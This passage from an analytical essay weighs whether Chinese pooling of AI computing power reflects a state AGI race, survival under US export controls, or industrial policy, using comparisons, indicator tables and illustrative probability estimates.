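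The evidence on suppliers is better. In *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) studied American companies whose Chinese customers had come under US export controls. These suppliers became more likely to drop Chinese customers, including those the controls didn't target, and together lost about $130 billion in market value. The study covers supply chains in general and doesn't measure compute pooling, but its findings point to another problem with comparing listed and unlisted firms. If a listing leads suppliers to drop unlisted firms too, the two groups will look alike even when listings do serious harm.

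Listings can also have less effect than they appear to. The Business Times reports that, according to procurement records, a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 while on a US export blacklist. A comparison of listed and unlisted firms would count that university as cut off from Nvidia.

### Shared public computing elsewhere

Governments that can buy Nvidia's best chips pool computing power too. The counts below are from 2025 and probably understate what these programmes have now.

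| Programme | Main users | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | Start-ups, small firms and researchers | 19 chosen by October 2025; the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany alone has about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| UK AI Research Resource | Researchers and start-ups | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and about 1,000 Intel chips in Cambridge |
| US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot | Academic researchers and students | No fixed total, because agencies and companies contribute capacity |
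| IndiaAI Mission | Start-ups, universities and public bodies | About 38,000 chips |

These programmes use several of China's methods. The EU builds supercomputers in different countries and lets outside users apply for time on them. The American pilot draws capacity from federal agencies and private companies. India pays part of the bill when approved users rent chips from private providers, and Hubei does something similar with computing vouchers. United Daily News reports that the vouchers go largely to chip design, health care, technology and animation.

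China isn't alone in planning very large clusters. In 2025 the European Commission proposed up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, which matches the upper end of the Chinese industry ministry's target for a single cluster. Nobody has ordered European companies to give up chips, so Europe hasn't made an AGI decision.

The motives mostly resemble those in Chinese industrial policy. Universities and start-ups can't afford thousands of chips, and governments don't want to depend entirely on a few American cloud companies. This is still a kind of scarcity, but it comes from a lack of money. India approved its programme in March 2024, ten months before Washington issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited chip exports to India and several EU members. Fear of US restrictions could have played some part later.

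Public computing programmes are therefore very weak evidence of an AGI decision. Suppose a government that has made such a decision has a 95% chance of setting up a programme, and a government that hasn't has a 90% chance. If we initially put the chance of an AGI decision at 10%, seeing a programme would raise it to only about 10.5%. The 90% is a guess. The four programmes were chosen because they exist, so they can't be used to estimate how often governments set one up. That would require also counting the countries that could afford shared computing but decided against it.

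The comparison also covers only part of what happens in China. The leading American labs train on capacity they own or rent commercially and do not need NAIRR. Public programmes abroad are a fair comparison for the Chinese network's small-business and university users, but they explain little about why Alibaba rents in Johor. The scale differs too, since Huawei's campus at Horinger probably has more than three times as much AI computing power as JUPITER.

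### Different causes for different forms

The comparison over time deserves the most weight of the three because it follows firms through changes in US policy that they didn't choose. It supports the survival explanation for renting abroad, since demand grew after at least two tightenings of the rules and two of the largest customers had tried to buy their own chips. The comparison between countries is good evidence that a state will organise shared computing even when it isn't under sanctions. Together, these comparisons suggest that US rules do much to explain why Moonshot was looking for computing power in Indonesia but have little to do with Hubei's computing node. The comparison between listed and unlisted firms is very weak evidence because the sample is tiny and state ties could produce the same result.

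US rules could still have made the state's network bigger, but this comparison can't show by how much, because no country that kept its access to Nvidia's chips is otherwise like China.

The leading Chinese labs still don't visibly take turns on the same cluster. If they start in 2027, the loss of foreign leases will be an obvious cause. But earlier shortages didn't lead to sharing, so it will still matter who arranged it.

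## Observations that would tell the explanations apart

If Chinese labs start sharing clusters in 2027, outsiders will learn more from the terms of the deal than from the sharing itself. A lab that rents another company's machines for a few weeks is probably just short of chips, but one that gets them for a year over the owner's objections must have a powerful backer.

The table lists eight things to look for and what each explanation predicts.

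| Observation | AGI decision | Survival explanation | Industrial-policy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the pooled chips | One lab, or a few that officials choose | Whoever can pay or strike a deal | Many firms, universities and public bodies |
| One training run or many users | One very large run, for months | Several runs, one after another | Many small jobs |
| Whether profitable services lose capacity | Yes, even if companies lose money | Only if a firm prefers to train its own model | No, since wider use is the aim |
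| Whether firms with enough chips have to contribute | Yes | No, though they may rent out spare chips | Perhaps idle chips, for payment |
| Whether staff and model secrets move with the chips | Yes | Only in a merger | No |
| Whether pooling persists when chips become available | Yes | No, it shrinks as contracts end | Yes |
| What leaders order in official documents | Reach AGI first, at a stated cost to other users | Help firms obtain chips | Cut waste, develop regions, buy Chinese |
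| Whether the effort is advertised or hidden | Mostly hidden | Quiet, for commercial reasons | Advertised |

An order from the Politburo to take chips from named companies for AGI would almost settle the question, but outsiders seldom see such orders, and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous in the documents they do see. Satellite images can show how big a data centre is, but not whether it is training a model or answering users' questions. Movement of staff and secrets between companies is weak evidence because it also happens in ordinary mergers. Silence about leases is weak evidence too, because companies have commercial reasons for it.

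The other four rows are the strongest: who gets the chips, whether companies have to give them up, whether paying customers lose out, and what happens when the shortage ends.

### A pool reserved for one lab

If officials reserved a large pool for one lab and turned away others that could pay, it would be hard to explain as survival or industrial policy. A data-centre owner trying to make money would take the other customers, and provincial officials would usually want them too. China assesses regional leaders on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Giving a whole cluster to one lab does little for most of those criteria.

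Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of seeing such a pool is 0.50 if China's leaders have made an AGI decision and 0.05 if they haven't. Seeing one then multiplies the odds of a decision by 10, which raises a 10% chance to about 53%. The first figure is no higher than 0.50 because leaders who have made the decision might back several labs at once, or might not have moved any chips yet. The 0.05 is less certain, because governments like national champions for many reasons. If it were 0.20, the odds would rise only 2.5 times, and the chance of a decision would be about 22%.

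Outsiders might detect a reserved pool if other labs complained that they couldn't rent from it at any price, or if one lab trained a model it plainly couldn't afford. A dominant tenant isn't enough evidence, because it may just have an ordinary lease. One customer, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of a data-centre company in Johor under such a lease. One lab could also end up with most of the chips because its competitors gave up. Graylin and colleagues report that the Shanghai exhibition had more than 100 AI models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026.

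If there is a chosen lab, DeepSeek is the obvious candidate. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned, with no conventional business model and a valuation that depends partly on investors expecting state support. However, DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in 2025 for lack of chips, and Beijing spread the H200s it allowed in among competing companies. In July 2026 Chinese labs were also still training their most advanced models largely on recent Nvidia chips that belonged to partners abroad, which would be odd for a lab with first claim on the chips in China.

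### Companies that have to give up chips

In the earlier example of three labs, the one with 13,000 of the 15,000 chips had almost nothing to gain from sharing. If a company in that position hands over its chips anyway, it is either getting something in return or has no choice. Scarcity can't easily explain why a company would be forced to share, because a shortage makes its chips more valuable to it. Industrial policy explains this only partly. Officials might tell a company to connect its idle machines to the national computing network, but taking busy machines would work against the policy's aim of reducing waste.

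The large cloud companies are the best place to look. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are publicly traded, so investors could notice if these companies kept buying chips while their own capacity stopped growing, and employees and customers might notice sooner.

It would be harder to find out whether a contribution was voluntary, meaning that the company could have refused and kept its chips. A Chinese company might offer chips to a state project because it wanted contracts or goodwill, or because it expected to be ordered to contribute if it didn't offer. Payment wouldn't show that the company had a choice either, since a government can force a sale at a fair price.

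State ownership could make this even less clear. Central and local governments both want shares in AI start-ups, according to Graylin and colleagues, and firms planning to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there. A government that owned enough of a company could have the board redirect the company's chips without issuing a public order.

In the known interventions, officials have steered SMIC's manufacturing capacity to Huawei and held up imports of the H200. Both left some companies with fewer chips than they wanted, but neither transferred a developer's existing chips to another developer. The most important detail here is how the state's network would work with the data centres of Alibaba and Tencent, which Bloomberg's sources on the 2 trillion yuan plan couldn't explain.

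### Paying customers who lose capacity

With so few chips, leaders racing to AGI would eventually have to accept slower chatbots and lost cloud revenue. If pooling were industrial policy, chatbots and cloud services would get priority, because the policy's main aim is for more people to use AI. A firm trying to survive would also protect the services that bring in its revenue, unless it was relying entirely on its next model.

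Anyone can watch for this, because companies publish their prices and usage limits, but the rationing of early 2026 shows that these can mislead. Suppose a company needs all 60,000 of its chips to serve its customers. If demand doubles, it has to turn away half of the requests. If demand stays the same but officials take 30,000 of the chips, it also has to turn away half. Customers get the same error message either way, but the company's accounts would differ, because in the first case it serves as many people as before and can charge them more, while in the second it serves half as many. The shortage in early 2026 looks like the first case, since demand had jumped.

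Chinese labs' sales to foreign customers may be the most useful thing to watch. Graylin and colleagues say that answering text questions earns the labs little at home, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad. If Beijing urgently needed chips for training, cutting off a programmer in Brazil would be less politically difficult than cutting off a factory in Guangdong. So far Beijing has taken care to leave these sales alone, even in its new proposals to restrict AI exports.

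### Pooling after the shortage ends

Only the survival explanation predicts less pooling once firms can get chips. If pooling doesn't fall then, that could rule out the explanation that most weakens pooling as evidence, but it wouldn't distinguish an AGI decision from industrial policy.

The explanations could be tested if BIS granted licences for large foreign rentals, Beijing released the H200s in Hong Kong, Chinese factories caught up with demand, or Washington took firms off its lists. Removal from the lists was the most common request from Chinese contacts at the Shanghai conference. Alibaba and Tencent were lobbying against US designations that they considered unjustified, though Huawei has apparently accepted that its listing is permanent. If a firm came off the Entity List, bought its own Nvidia chips and stopped renting from a state centre, scarcity would be a good explanation for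 why it had been renting.

Pooling could also continue after the restrictions were lifted, even if they caused it. Some contracts for capacity in South-East Asia run for five to seven years, so only new contracts would help tell the explanations apart. Labs have spent a lot of engineering time making their models work with Chinese hardware, and they won't abandon that work as soon as a better chip arrives. Critics of the export controls argue that such workarounds become permanent, even though Washington can reverse its rules at any time. A firm short of money would also keep renting, however many chips were for sale.

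Nobody has been able to run this test yet. The first H200s arrived only in August 2026, in limited numbers, and three months later the remote access rule made the shortage worse.

### The July talks on foreign access to models

Three recent Chinese policies can look like preparations for a race to AGI but have little to do with pooling. The first became public on 8 July 2026. Officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu attended. One of Reuters' three unnamed sources said officials also talked about treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund AI start-ups.

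The Financial Times reported similar talks later that month. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which summarises the newspaper's report, says the ministry discussed stopping foreigners from downloading models' weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and limiting transfers of important data for training abroad. Foreign customers could still use the models online.

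A government would want to keep its companies' best models at home if it expected those companies to build AGI, but also if it had merely noticed how valuable the models were. The American company Meta had agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and in April China's state planner ordered Meta to undo the deal. Chinese officials were also worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding software flaws, against China. Beijing may simply have been copying the US government, which in June barred foreign nationals from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, and later lifted the controls on Fable.

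The idea of limiting data transfers bears most directly on pooling. It would make training abroad harder just when Chinese labs depended on it. For a leadership in a hurry, that would make sense only if it had chips ready for those labs at home. It could have prepared them secretly, but Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe in November suggests that at least one leading lab hadn't heard about it.

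### The October draft export controls

On 16 October the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of export controls. Of these, 23 concern AI. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that companies would need a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model if it met any one of three tests:

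- its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters (adjustable settings)
- it ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities.

No released Chinese model met the first test when ChinaTalk (2026) examined the draft in October. The largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four models met the second test, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The results differ because Chinese labs save compute by building very large models that use only a small part of their parameters for each task. Such a model can have trillions of parameters and still take fairly little compute to train.

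The first threshold, 10²⁶ operations, is also a useful measure of concentration. At the speed in the three-lab example, a run of that size would occupy about 32,000 H100s for three months, or all of Huawei's Horinger campus for about five weeks. A Chinese model trained with more operations than that would show that many chips had been kept on one job. Those chips could all belong to one company, such as Alibaba, so the model would be a reason to ask where the chips came from but would not by itself show that firms had pooled them.

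The draft fits the technology-protection explanation very well. Besides AI, it covers solar panels and gene therapies, which aren't needed for AGI but are also areas where Chinese companies are strong. The Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describe routine updates that stop core technologies from leaking abroad, and they mention no grand plan for AI. One entry in the draft covers methods for linking and scheduling clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips. China has had to become good at this because its chips are weaker, so the government may see its pooling technology as worth protecting in its own right.

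The ministry gave safety as its main reason, saying that terrorists or other hostile groups could use some of the technologies to attack infrastructure or government systems, and that AI must remain under human control. The draft would ban exports of certain tools for generating malicious code. The ministry called the revision routine and said it wasn't aimed at any country, though an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) thought it went beyond routine maintenance.

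Bargaining is a plausible motive too, because a draft that officials can tighten, soften or drop is useful while the United States is deciding which Chinese firms to take off a blacklist. ChinaTalk describes the catalogue as a list of technologies that give Beijing leverage because other countries depend on China for them. Recent additions had mostly concerned rare earths, magnets and batteries. Beijing added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

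The exemptions are hard to reconcile with a race to AGI, because a government that believed its labs were close to AGI would presumably not make it so easy for them to give their work to competitors. Models whose weights are already public would fall outside the controls. Companies that wanted to publish new ones could get automatic licences, with practically immediate approval, according to Xinhua's report of the ministry's explanation. Foreigners could keep using restricted models through apps and online services. ChinaTalk points out that companies also have an incentive to release their largest models quickly, before the rules become final.

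The October draft also looks milder than what officials discussed in July. At the Shanghai conference that month, heads of Chinese labs said they faced no pressure to stop publishing weights. Graylin and colleagues suggested that the labs might not know about the plans, that officials might disagree among themselves, or that the restrictions might be narrower than a general ban. The draft supports the last possibility, although the main companies may also have talked the ministry out of something stricter. The ministry said it had listened to their views before publishing the draft, according to the full statement on the Chinese site IT Home.

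The licensing rules weren't in force by early December. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still treated them as a proposal on 3 December. One part took effect at once, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies with the ministry. ChinaTalk says no earlier draft came with such a requirement. Officials will learn from the register who is sending AI technology abroad, but it won't give them control over anybody's chips.

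If the final version drops the automatic licences for publishing weights, or stops foreigners from using Chinese models online, it will fit an AGI decision somewhat better. It will also fit technology protection better, so the odds should change only slightly.

### Travel limits on AI staff

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' version of the report, *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, says officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. In September the government extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed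 sources.

China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state companies. Most of the researchers and executives weren't working on anything comparable to a nuclear weapon, so travel restrictions don't by themselves show that China is running something like a Manhattan Project. The rules now also cover private firms, which is new.

Fear of losing people and secrets is enough to explain this. The authorities had already barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country while they investigated the sale to Meta. According to the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk, separate rules that took effect on 15 September let officials stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-transfer rules in ways that could harm China's industrial or technological security. Bargaining is a less likely motive here than for the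 export controls, because Beijing imposed the limits quietly. Washington learned of them from the press, so they would give Beijing little leverage in negotiations.

The travel limits keep engineers in China, but an Alibaba researcher who can't take a holiday in Japan still works for Alibaba. It would be much stronger evidence if officials moved senior researchers from Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot to one lab, particularly if those companies' chips went too.

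The July talks, the draft controls and the travel limits also shouldn't count as three independent signs, because they all followed the Manus deal and would be natural responses to the same worry that China was losing valuable technology.

### CSET's proposal for a "watchboard"

A standing system for collecting such signs might help analysts avoid overreacting to the latest one. Hannas, Chang and colleagues at CSET (2022) proposed one four years before these events, in *China's Advanced AI Research*. Their "watchboard" would use public sources to track Chinese progress towards general AI and send out warnings. They proposed it partly because they feared that Americans would take alarming claims about China at face value and start a needless arms race, as the US had done over an imaginary "missile gap" with the Soviet Union.

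They had already built part of the system, starting with a database of people and organisations doing relevant research, including speakers at AGI conferences since 2009 and authors of Chinese journal articles. They planned to search this database, several large collections of scientific papers, and the internet and news services for 100 to 200 keywords in Chinese and English. Analysts who read Chinese would then check the results. Running the system would take about eleven staff.

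The list of warning signs is long and rather mixed. It includes:

- larger or more concentrated stocks of compute, including machines that networks link together
- secret AI programmes
- important researchers, or whole lines of research, that disappear from public view
- known researchers moving to the same place
- bigger budgets and buildings
- statements of intent.

It also includes a rise in research on monkeys and apes, because some Chinese scientists hope to reach general AI by studying brains.

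A 2017 survey of the world's AGI projects dropped Xiamen University, whose main project had ended years before. When the CSET team searched again in 2021, they found a revived AI institute there whose staff were publishing with Tencent and Huawei and talking openly about AGI. They didn't find a major AGI programme, but they thought the university was moving back towards one.

The team missed Wuhan, even though the information was public. The city's scientists had received two brain-research grants worth about $10.2 million and $2.8 million. The average grant in the team's data was under $120,000, and the team set both aside as outliers. It also overlooked the opening of Wuhan's AI computing centre in May 2021.

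Analysts could have used the system to see that compute was becoming more concentrated, but probably not to learn why. Hannas and colleagues set out to learn who was taking which steps towards general AI, based on public statements and other visible activity. They used "general AI" for any broadly capable system because they thought the term AGI was no longer useful. The system therefore covered much more than decisions about AGI, and a computing centre for small businesses could trigger the same alert as one reserved for a national project.

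Their list includes only signs that would raise suspicion, so an analyst who used it alone would never record that Beijing had turned away H200s or made it easy for labs to publish their weights. The system would be more useful for judging motives if it also recorded who controlled each pool, who lost chips to it, and which US rules had changed shortly before. Even then, analysts would have to infer motives from the results.

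### How much weight absent signs deserve

As Wuhan shows, a sign may be missing because nobody looked for it. If no one has searched company accounts or procurement records for chips that changed hands under pressure, the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such transfers took place.

When people have looked for a sign and not found it, its absence is stronger evidence the more likely they were to find it if it existed. The next table covers the reserved pool again, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05 and a starting chance of 10%.

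| How often outsiders notice a reserved pool | Chance of a decision if they see one | Chance if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 53% | 5.5% |
| 40% of the time | 53% | 8.3% |
| 30% with a decision, 90% without | 27% | 9.0% |

Seeing no pool would roughly halve the chance of a decision if outsiders always noticed pools, but it would barely change that chance if they noticed them only 40% of the time.

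The last row is probably the most realistic. A government would try to hide a pool it had set up for AGI, whereas a province would publicly announce one it had built for a favoured local firm. A visible pool is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, because we can't observe the secret ones.

A Politburo order can be kept secret among a few people, and a project with a modest number of chips could be almost anywhere, as in Webster's conjecture about Beijing Military City. China's spy agency reportedly helped companies obtain chips for at least two years before the public heard about the campaign. If labs learn to train large models across distant sites, even a big project might not need an unusual building. But taking a million chips from their owners would be much harder to hide, because the owners and their customers would notice.

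If China's leaders had made a decision in October 2026, they might not have moved any chips by December, so the lack of visible changes is better evidence about 2025 than about the last few months.

The absence of several signs of a reserved computing pool should not be treated as several independent pieces of evidence against it. If secrecy hides the pool, it may well also hide the order that created it and the researchers who work there.

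Analysts can learn more from the absence of a sign if they decide in advance what they expect to see and by when. Suppose an analyst thinks China is putting 40% of its compute into a single AGI project, or about 1.8 million H100-equivalents on the Institute for Progress's estimate of the total. She could predict that the big cloud companies would have to cut their services noticeably within a year. If they were still growing after a year, she would have to lower her estimate, and she couldn't fairly keep it by deciding that the project was better hidden than she had thought.
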